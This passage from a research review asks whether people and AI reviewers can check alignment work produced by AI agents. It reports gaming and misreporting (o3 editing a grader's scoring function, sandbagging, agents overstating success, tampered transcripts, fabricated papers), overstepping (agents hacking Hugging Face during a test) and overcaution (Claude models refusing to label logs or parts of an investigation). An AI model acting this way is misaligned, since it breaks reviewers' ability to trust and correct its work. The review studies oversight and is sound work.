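A team could simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick the few papers that matter most. The assessment would then have fewer links to trace, but it would depend on the agent's choice of papers, which is hard to supervise.

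### Testing what people did not design

Another response is to judge the agents' methods purely by experiment. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the May 2026 paper, and other colleagues had earlier argued that this saves people less work than they might expect. They considered a case where AI designs a method for building safe models, and people accept or reject the method using tests they designed themselves.

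Suppose an AI controller tries thousands of ways to train a model and keeps one that passes every test. To trust the result, people need to explain why the tests are still meaningful after so much searching, and why the controller could not have found an unsafe model that passes them. The explanation must cover the whole procedure, including the controller. Irving and colleagues think this is about as hard as explaining why a method people wrote themselves is safe. In their terms, automated safety work that people check only by experiment collapses into ordinary human-designed safety work.

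People who make this case don't conclude that automation is useless, since it could still make the research much faster. But before starting, people should write down the argument for trusting the tests, and then ask whether a simpler procedure with less automation would satisfy the same argument. If they instead let AI invent new kinds of experiment and explain why they work, they must check the explanations and should decide in advance how good those explanations have to be. A strong counterexample would be an AI-designed method that people could use test results to show is safe, with much less argument than a human-designed method needs.

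This limits what the ten-failures study can support. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the main problem lies with the people who commission the work. Wentworth compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an engineer for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client knows too little to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects that people who outsource alignment to AI may likewise ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer or mistake a confident fraud for an expert. They also won't notice that anything has gone wrong, so they can't fix it by trying again. Better interfaces could prevent some of these mistakes, but only if the designers already know what the mistakes are. Wentworth advises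 people who hope to outsource alignment to get better at it themselves, and thinks even partial understanding would help.

The argument may rule out too much. Leike's examples of buyers and employers suggest that people can often judge work they couldn't do. If nobody could recognise a good solution to alignment, a person who found one without AI would also have no way to convince anyone else. Wentworth's advice still holds despite both objections, since a buyer who understands more will usually check better.

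Anthropic found some support for this in data on its coding agent, Claude Code. People who knew a task's subject well succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, while coding skill did not matter in the same way. But faulty code often fails visibly, unlike a faulty judgement about what a test reveals. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which non-specialists with AI help would judge research that specialists can already judge reliably. If the non-specialists did as well as the specialists, Wentworth's case would be much weaker.

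David Africa, whose research question one of the CRUX agents tried to answer, also thinks that judgement is the bottleneck. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) says that AI is rapidly automating technical work. The remaining work is to turn a vague concern into a precise question and decide whether the question still captures the concern. AI can suggest questions, but in March 2026 Africa thought it unlikely that AI would replace human judgement of them within 18 months. If the question misses the concern, an agent can answer it perfectly and its assessment will still be misleading.

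### Whether better agents would be enough

Bowkis and colleagues want agents that are better at hard-to-supervise tasks. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), disputes that more capable models would solve the problem. If AI ability were what limits alignment research, the research would speed up as models became more dangerous, and some researchers and forecasters expect most of it to take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues instead that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

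A figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote from Anthropic shows how this could be true. Claude sessions reportedly spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An infinitely fast model would then finish a session only 1.25 times as fast, because the waits would remain. Removing the waits would make the session five times as fast.

That gives companies a strong reason to remove people rather than add more. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this, and report that some expect AI to develop its own successors without people in the loop between 2027 and 2028. A company could eliminate the delay this way without gaining any ability to judge the results. Reviewers, labelled test sets and rules for accepting evidence would help in a short critical period only if they were ready before it began.

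The position paper's claim would look wrong if confirmed alignment results increased in step with models' abilities at organisations that had changed little else. More papers would not be enough, because agents can already produce papers.

### How far the argument reaches

Safety assessments by people have some of the same faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence, but concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

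The survey is an example of the kind of inference that Bowkis and colleagues think people make badly. But outsiders noticed the problem within a few months, which is evidence against the idea that such errors usually go undetected. The evidence isn't strong, because reviewers can't count the errors they also missed.

Real incidents can also correct an assessment. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Bowkis and colleagues say alignment cannot rely on this kind of correction by experience. It was possible here because the break-ins were not catastrophic, and it came only after models had entered real systems.

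The argument also applies to only some uses of agents' work. Even if Bowkis and colleagues are right about overall safety assessments, agents could still be valuable for suggesting leads and writing code. A team would have to check such work again before using it as evidence of safety, and could easily forget to do so with a large collection of papers.

One reader of the paper objected that people who know agents' work is unreliable will discount it. Millions of AI-written papers might then influence opinion no more than thousands of human ones, and the plan would achieve less than hoped without creating false confidence. This seems plausible for faults that people already know about, and a team that treated the ten papers as two would come close to the right answer. But the correct discount depends on the chance that the shared assumption is false. If that chance is 20%, the odds in favour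 of safety are 5 to 1, and if it is 2%, they are about 48 to 1. Reading the papers more carefully may not reveal which figure is closer to the truth.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing how much research people have to judge. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, which they call a compactification. These would be new pieces of research rather than summaries, designed to capture as much as possible of the earlier findings. To score them, a separate agent would read only the new outputs and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. Researchers could train agents to raise this score, and people could check the few resulting outputs much more closely.

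The score measures agreement with the original papers, whether or not they are right. If all ten papers depend on the same false assumption, a perfect compactification will probably depend on it too, and the odds will stay at about 5 to 1. But a reviewer with two studies to examine instead of ten, or ten instead of a thousand, has more time to find the assumption and test it. Engineers who write safety cases also use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which can help with the dependencies people know about.

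Better training could also help, but it has a similar weakness. Researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting something other than honesty.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. If reviewers caught nearly all the errors, including errors in interpreting the evidence, and kept doing so as agents improved, the claim that errors survive review would be much harder to maintain. If they caught fewer with each new generation of agents, the case for relying on experts with AI help would weaken. It would weaken further if an assessment passed both internal and outside review and then turned out to be wrong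 because of an assumption that nobody had listed.

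## Can human reviewers keep up?

Leike's case for letting agents do alignment research assumes that people can check work much faster than they could do it. In Leike's example, reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes about 1% as long as writing it. Checking can take relatively longer in other professional work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, it said leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times as fast as experts. But as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*, the benchmark's own paper puts the speedup from GPT-5 at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert has reviewed every output and redone the failures. Checking took about 28% as long as doing the task, so the speedup would have been limited to 3.6 times even if every output had been perfect. A better model would not raise that limit unless its work were also quicker to check.

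These figures include the reviewers' time but not the errors they missed. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, which contains two wrong numbers. One finds and fixes both in 34 minutes, and the other approves the draft in six. The second analyst looks faster but leaves the errors for someone else to deal with later. Checking keeps the total work low only if it is quick and catches most of the flaws.

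### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three did over three visits to OpenAI, totalling six days.

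The agents produced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, reading them would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other agents, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of subagents. In each main search, agents checked every transcript for one of twelve kinds of behaviour, listed the relevant passages, explained their context and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. OpenAI supplied the roughly \$400,000 of model credits used for this work and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens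 a minute.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At three minutes a page, reading a thousand pages once takes 50 hours, and three people working 12-hour days for six days have 216 hours between them. The investigators also had to interview researchers, design the searches and write their own report. They had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

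Spot checks were hard because the original messages made little sense without much context. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the records, was a stage of a project. They learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The analysis was also often hard to understand, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed successful tampering with the transcripts, and the investigators discovered the tampering only on their third visit. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious act without making that clear. When the investigators asked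 a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the concern. METR expects that other errors remain.

The investigators could check some of the work without reading much of it. To find out whether their data were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript each came from. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, so the agent had missed half of those in the data. But the investigators could tell from either count that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and a new search traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

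The agents' estimates of when each action happened were also easy to check. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with its estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, but the worst was nine hours off. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 more actions as a further check.

METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. It also says that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. The investigators benefited from using agents they knew to be unreliable, because otherwise nearly all of the record would have gone unread. But they could measure the reliability of only some of the results, and they had to take many of the accounts of what agents did and why largely on trust.

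### What reviewers miss

The investigators were in a hurry, but reviewers under less pressure also miss a lot. Medical journals have measured this by planting errors in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

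For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found between 29% and 33% of the major errors: 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, gives a similar range for controlled trials in general.

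After the first paper, some of the *BMJ* reviewers received training, in person or from a self-taught package. They found more major errors at first, but according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Choosing reviewers may help more than training them. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives the standard deviation of the number of errors each reviewer reported in the first paper as 1.9. If every reviewer had been equally likely to report each error, it would have been about 1.4, so some reviewers consistently reported more than others.

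These counts may understate the reviewers' ability. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, probably the one used in the 1998 trial. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more, but the editors never asked. Greenhalgh argues that reviewing is about interpretation and judgement, and objects that the journal treated it as spotting errors.

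Greenhalgh's approach makes sense for triage, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject an output. But it works less well when an output has only one flaw. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of spotting each of nine flaws will find at least one 96% of the time, but will miss a single flaw 70% of the time. In the earlier example of 200 outputs, half of them sound, reviewers passed 30% of the flawed outputs, and 25% of the accepted outputs were wrong. If reviewers passed 70% of the flawed outputs instead, 44% of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

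Reviewers of machine-learning papers also let errors through. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applied an AI checker to 2,500 published papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in the mathematics. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on where they were published. These figures are rough because the checker also makes errors.

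### Two committees for the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice had two committees independently judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, the result Leike cited. In both experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

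When the 2021 organisers asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw in each to be fatal.

Reviewers seem to be better at spotting bad work than at choosing the best. Cortes and Lawrence found that among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant relation to later citations. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special attention, and agreed on only three. Citations measure influence more than soundness, but these results suggest that a team should use quick human reviews to discard bad outputs, not to find the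 best few.

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that review decisions had become less consistent. However, the number of reviewers also grew, from 1,474 to more than 8,000, so there were about 1.1 submissions per reviewer in both years. An alignment team whose agents produce five times as much work will not usually have five times as many reviewers, so the NeurIPS experiments can't show how well the team's reviewers would cope.

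### Accepting a machine's answer

People who check a machine's work may also show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A team that reads mainly what its agents highlight is especially at risk of the second error.

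In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that they attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If they are right, reviewers with too much to read should be more likely to over-rely on AI. The safety report describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

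Time pressure may make errors from wrong AI advice larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images, saw an AI system's estimate and could then change their own. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement 29 times. The 7% rate was the same under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The sample was too small for firm conclusions. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers who missed the deadline wrote shorter reviews and were more generous and less confident, although people who submit late may differ in other ways.

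Experts working in their own field seem to resist automation bias better than others. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. But expertise does not always protect people. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

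METR's investigators were experts who distrusted their agents, but they still had to defer to them because they lacked the time to check. Reducing automation bias would not have solved that problem. None of these experiments tested how a fixed group of reviewers performs as their workload grows, which is what an alignment team most needs to know.

### What makes checking cheap

Lijo uses a simple model to work out how long a reviewer should spend on each output. Suppose a share q of outputs is flawed, and a reviewer who keeps looking takes an average of κ minutes to find a flaw, with the same chance of success in each further minute. After V minutes, the share of outputs with an undiscovered flaw is q e^(−V/κ). An undiscovered flaw costs c minutes of work later, and one that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less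 than a minute of later work, which happens when

q e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The right-hand side does not depend on q. As long as checking is worthwhile at all, the same share of the outputs a reviewer accepts under this rule will be flawed however often the agents are wrong, so better agents only save the reviewer time. In Lijo's example, an undiscovered flaw wastes ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes. The table applies those figures to agents that are wrong half the time and agents that are wrong 5% of the time.

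| Average time to find a flaw | Checking time, agents wrong 50% of the time | Flawed outputs let through | Checking time, agents wrong 5% of the time | Flawed outputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.8% | 9 minutes | 0.8% |
| 20 minutes | 54 minutes | 3.4% | 8 minutes | 3.4% |
| 60 minutes | 96 minutes | 10% | None | 5% |

When flaws take five minutes to find, making the agents ten times as accurate saves 11 minutes per output. With agents that are wrong half the time, reducing the time needed to find a flaw from an hour to five minutes saves 75 minutes and cuts the share of flawed outputs that get through from 10% to under 1%. A team may therefore gain more from making its agents' work easier to check than from making the agents more accurate. In this model, a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any flaw, but that isn't true of the blind spots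 that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

How long a reviewer takes to find a flaw depends a great deal on whether they can run a test that would clearly show the claim is wrong. In the weak-to-strong study, Anthropic's researchers could check the agents' methods quickly, partly because they needed to study only the highest-scoring ones and could run those on new data. METR's investigators could test the estimated times in a similar way, but they could check an agent's explanation of another agent's actions only by reading the transcript.

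The length of the work matters most when no test can settle whether it is right. Reading a hundred random messages was enough to reveal a gap in a huge set of transcripts, but reading a small sample of a thousand-page analysis could not show that its main interpretation was right. Reviewers also need to understand what they read, and the drifting language in the Arcadia runs made that difficult even when the score was perfect. A test can show that a method works without explaining why, so a reviewer who needs the explanation still has to read the work itself.

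### Rules for reports and reviewers

These findings suggest some working rules, although most of the evidence comes from outside alignment research. A report should contain no more statements than its reviewer has time to check. If the reviewer can verify ten statements in the hour available, the agent should submit one main claim and about ten supporting statements, on a page or two. Anything else can go in an appendix, which the reviewer should sample at random so that the agent doesn't decide everything that gets read.

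For each statement, the agent should give the file or passage that supports it, the number of attempts behind it, and a quick test that could prove it wrong. The agent should also list what it planned but did not do, because reviewers easily overlook missing information, as the AI reviewers in Litvak's study did.

A structured form can help reviewers notice missing details. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 junior reviewers used an online tool to check whether papers on clinical trials reported the necessary details. They identified inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. They had also completed a training module, so the form may not account for the whole difference.

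Reviewers should look at the data and write down their own conclusion before they read the agent's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce it too, but only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

Reviewers should also know how often the agents are wrong and, if unsure, err towards overestimating the error rate. In Lijo's model, when a flaw takes five minutes to find, a reviewer who thinks the agents are ten times as reliable as they are saves about 12 minutes of checking and repairs per output, but the extra errors make the total loss 33.5 minutes. Underestimating the agents by the same factor wastes only seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect of overestimating reliability on an AI reviewer checking company figures. When the reviewer believed that the drafts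 had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. Human reviewers may respond differently to the same mistaken belief.

The number of reviewer hours should determine how much work the agents submit. In the earlier example, reading each promising output twice took an average of 1.6 hours per output submitted. Three reviewers who can each read critically for 20 hours a week could handle about 37 outputs a week. If the agents produce 200, reading them all would leave 18 minutes for each. For work that has to be right, the team should choose 37, at random or with an automatic filter, and leave the rest unused. Reviewers can also save time by stopping once they find a fatal flaw.

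### How to measure the cost of checking

A randomised experiment could show how much time people save by checking agents' work instead of doing it themselves. Researchers would receive alignment tasks that take a day or two. Some would do them unaided, and others would get an agent's output to check and correct. Auditors would then look for flaws in all the final versions without knowing which ones began as an agent's output. The organisers would plant some hard-to-recognise flaws in the agents' outputs, including errors in interpreting results, so that the audit covered them.

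Lijo combines the two measurements into a break-even time, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of flawed outputs. Suppose checking an agent's work saves 12 hours on a 16-hour task but leaves ten more flawed outputs in every hundred. Using the agent saves time overall only if each extra flaw takes less than 120 hours to deal with later. That tradeoff would be acceptable for most small experiments, but not for evidence that a model is safe to release.

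The organisers should also vary the length of the reports, whether reviewers can run a decisive test, and how many outputs each reviewer gets per week. They would need about 95 flawed outputs in each group to reliably distinguish reviewers who miss 30% of flaws from reviewers who miss 50%, and more if each reviewer judges several outputs. If heavily loaded reviewers still worked much faster than the researchers who did the tasks themselves, and left no more flaws, Leike's claim would hold for tasks like these. If reviewers missed many more flaws as their load grew, even with short reports and decisive tests, running more agents would not help until the team found more reviewers or another way to check the outputs.

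## Can AI reviewers stretch human attention?

If agents submit 200 outputs a week and people have time to read 37 carefully, something has to decide which 37. An AI model could read all 200, including the logs and code, at a small fraction of what people would cost. How much this helps depends on what the model has to find. Recent tests cover three jobs: spotting agents that cheat, working out what happened in an incident, and finding errors in research papers.

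### Auditing transcripts for cheating

To test an AI auditor, researchers need records that people have already labelled. METR (2025) published a set called MALT, with 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them. In 103 runs, an agent cheated without being prompted to, which METR calls reward hacking. One agent, asked to speed up a program that trains a model, linked to an existing model instead of training one. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability, so it instructed models to do this and edited the instructions out of their recorded reasoning.

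Hall and Thompson reran METR's test in October for *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Claude models refused to label the logs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, where an auditor flags one clean run in 20, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking as 98%. Because that figure is based on at most 103 natural examples, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93%.

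Reward hacking usually leaves clear evidence. In one run, OpenAI's o3 noticed that its program shared a code library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the auditors caught this. METR had found that seeing an agent's reasoning made little difference to detection, because the cheating appears in the code. An overstated conclusion leaves no such evidence, so an auditor that catches 98% of cheating may catch a much smaller share of the flaws in honest research.

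### When most transcripts are clean

METR warns that the share of bad runs in its dataset is a poor guide to how common they are in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a better idea. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The table applies a 5% false-alarm rate to 10,000 transcripts.

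| Transcripts with misconduct | True alarms if the auditor catches 98% | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Share if the auditor catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 250 | 95% | 94% |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% | 64% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% | 2% |

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would result if 3% to 4% of transcripts contained misconduct.

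The auditor can save people a lot of time even when most of its alarms are false. If 2% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, people would read the 686 it flags instead of all 10,000 and still see 196 of the 200 bad ones. At 15 minutes per transcript, that takes about 170 hours instead of 2,500.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where people need to catch nearly every case. The estimates also need care when misbehaviour is rare. A team that measured the false-alarm rate on METR's 1,014 reviewed clean runs would know it only to within about 1.3 percentage points. If the auditor then flagged 6.9% of new transcripts, the estimated share with misconduct could be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.4%. If people read a random 100 of the 686 alarms, that range would narrow to between 1.4% and 2.6%.

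Flawed research is much more common than cheating, so it belongs in the top row. There, false alarms are a minor problem, and the number of flaws the reviewer misses matters most.

### Reconstructing an incident

Ryan Greenblatt called the Hugging Face investigation, in which agents did most of the reading, a "slop-vestigation". *How good are slop-vestigators?*, published in September 2026, tests how well agents can investigate on their own. Researchers had found a swarm of OpenAI agents communicating through a message board on an obscure German wiki, and had published the logs and a report. The benchmark's creators took 38 findings from the report, gave agents the logs, and asked each to work out what had happened. Agents had between ten minutes and two hours to write up to 3,000 words.

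According to the summary, the best models covered up to 51% of the findings. This seems to refer to the top average score of 51.5%, but 30% of that score depends on how well the report's opening summary tells the story, so it isn't purely a share of findings. Claude Opus 5 achieved this score, although in all three two-hour runs it refused part of the work and an older model took over. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% after ten minutes and 48.6% after two hours. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it left out things it had discovered. When the researchers asked it for a longer report, its coverage rose by six points, the largest gain of any model.

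The benchmark leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real investigation. Its agents received a fixed set of logs, whereas METR's investigators first had to notice that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. The score has no separate penalty for false statements, and an agent gets no credit for a true finding that the human report missed. The score also depends on an AI grader, Claude Fable 5.1. The grader came within 0.1 of the researchers' scores on 26 of 30 items, but the researchers had seen the grader's scores before settling their own.

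A person who read only the best agent's report would therefore have missed much of what happened. Such a report is useful for deciding where to look first, but it can't show that nothing else happened.

### Errors in research papers

In 2025, AI reviewers were poor at finding errors in published papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged, in 32 cases by retracting the paper. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors, so o3's detection rate rose from 18.4% with one attempt to 37.8% with four.

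Newer models do much better on some tests. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI reviewers for a project that had generated 1,000 economics papers with AI. They made a catalogue of research errors and measured how many each reviewer caught. The first reasoning models caught around 30%. About 18 months after their release, by February 2026, the best models caught about five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol caught 99%. Over the past year, the cost of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about 90.

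The rise from 21% to 99% overstates the progress, because SPOT used errors that authors and reviewers had missed, while the later test used errors from a known catalogue. The 99% also applies only to papers with a single error, and detection fell when papers contained several. The AI reviewers' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when people could skip a check.

Other 2026 tests found lower detection rates. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to review astrophysics papers with planted errors. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3% but barely helped GPT-5.5. With those instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 81.1% of the errors in machine-learning papers. Two small models that other researchers had trained to review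 papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on the judgement of 45 scientists, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8%, meaning nearly all its criticisms held up, but it found only 26.6% of the issues in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 found 38.4% with a precision of 75.5%. A team could reasonably act on an objection from GPT-5.4, but a lack of objections would be little evidence that a paper is sound.

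Some AI reviewers also focus on the wrong problems. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark based on conference papers, describes an AI reviewer that found more minor flaws than human reviewers but fewer fatal methodological errors. Ranking papers by the number of AI comments could therefore put a badly formatted paper below one with a false conclusion.

Test scores can be misleading for other reasons too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) notes that models may have seen a paper during training, and that most tests give them text without figures. It used conference submissions newer than the models' training data.

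### What a finished paper hides

A reviewer who sees only the paper has to rely on what the writer chose to include. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. Three older OpenAI models reviewed them, with acceptance thresholds based on real conference decisions. The reviewers accepted 67% or 82% of the papers that claimed extraordinary improvements, depending on the threshold. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and could not revise the papers in response to their comments.

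AI reviewers often noticed a problem and accepted the paper anyway. When o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it still scored the paper high enough for acceptance in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on which method GPT-5 had used to make the paper persuasive. The researchers then told reviewers to look for fabrication and tested them on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that drew a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%.

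The team could have used the warnings directly, by rejecting every flagged paper. In this test, o3 flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers and 44.9% of the real ones. A pass from o3 would therefore have tripled the odds that a paper was real, about as much as a pass from the human reader in the earlier example, but the team would have lost nearly half of the real papers. The other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers.

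Logs and code can reveal what a paper leaves out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system has an internal judge that chooses which experiment to develop or report. The researchers gave the best test score to the experiment with the worst training and validation results, and The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials. It never chose the worst experiment when the test scores agreed with the other results. Readers could not detect this selection from a paper that reports only the chosen experiment.

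Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect this fault and three others: badly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics, and test data leaking into training. Half of the projects contained the fault in question.

| What the reviewer saw | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

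When the reviewer saw only the paper, a pass was almost no evidence that a project was sound, because it passed 56% of sound projects and 53% of faulty ones. With the logs and code, it passed 70% of sound projects and 22% of faulty ones, so about 76% of the projects it passed were sound. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. The researchers had added some of the faults themselves, and these may have been easier to find than natural ones.

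Current models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a better model still can't read an experiment that the paper omits. Litvak's psychology papers provide a 2026 example of omissions. In one, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing.

### Familiar work and shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may rate work too generously when it comes from the same model or a closely related one, perhaps because the style and reasoning are familiar. Hall and Thompson leave this possible self-preference for later research. *BadScientist* can't settle the question either, because the writer and all three reviewers were OpenAI models.

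Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own work highly because the work is good. One solution is to have two models grade both their own and each other's reports. Suppose each gives its own reports an average of 7 and the other's an average of 6. A difference in quality alone can't explain those scores, since it would lead both models to prefer the same reports. Human graders who don't know which model wrote each report could then show whether either model's preference is right.

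*How good are slop-vestigators?* tested for a related bias, a model's loyalty to its own company. OpenAI models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from inside an AI company. The researchers then changed the names and network addresses so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. OpenAI models still rarely suggested this, and the researchers found no statistically significant loyalty. However, they didn't change how the agents wrote, so any bias towards a familiar style would remain. Paraphrasing every message might remove it, but the researchers considered this too costly and hard to do well.

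Even an impartial reviewer can share the writer's blind spots and miss the same flaw. Combining different models helped in Litvak's experiment, but only up to a point. The best single system caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and the general-purpose models together caught 91. Adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, unlike in SPOT, perhaps because newer models give more consistent answers.

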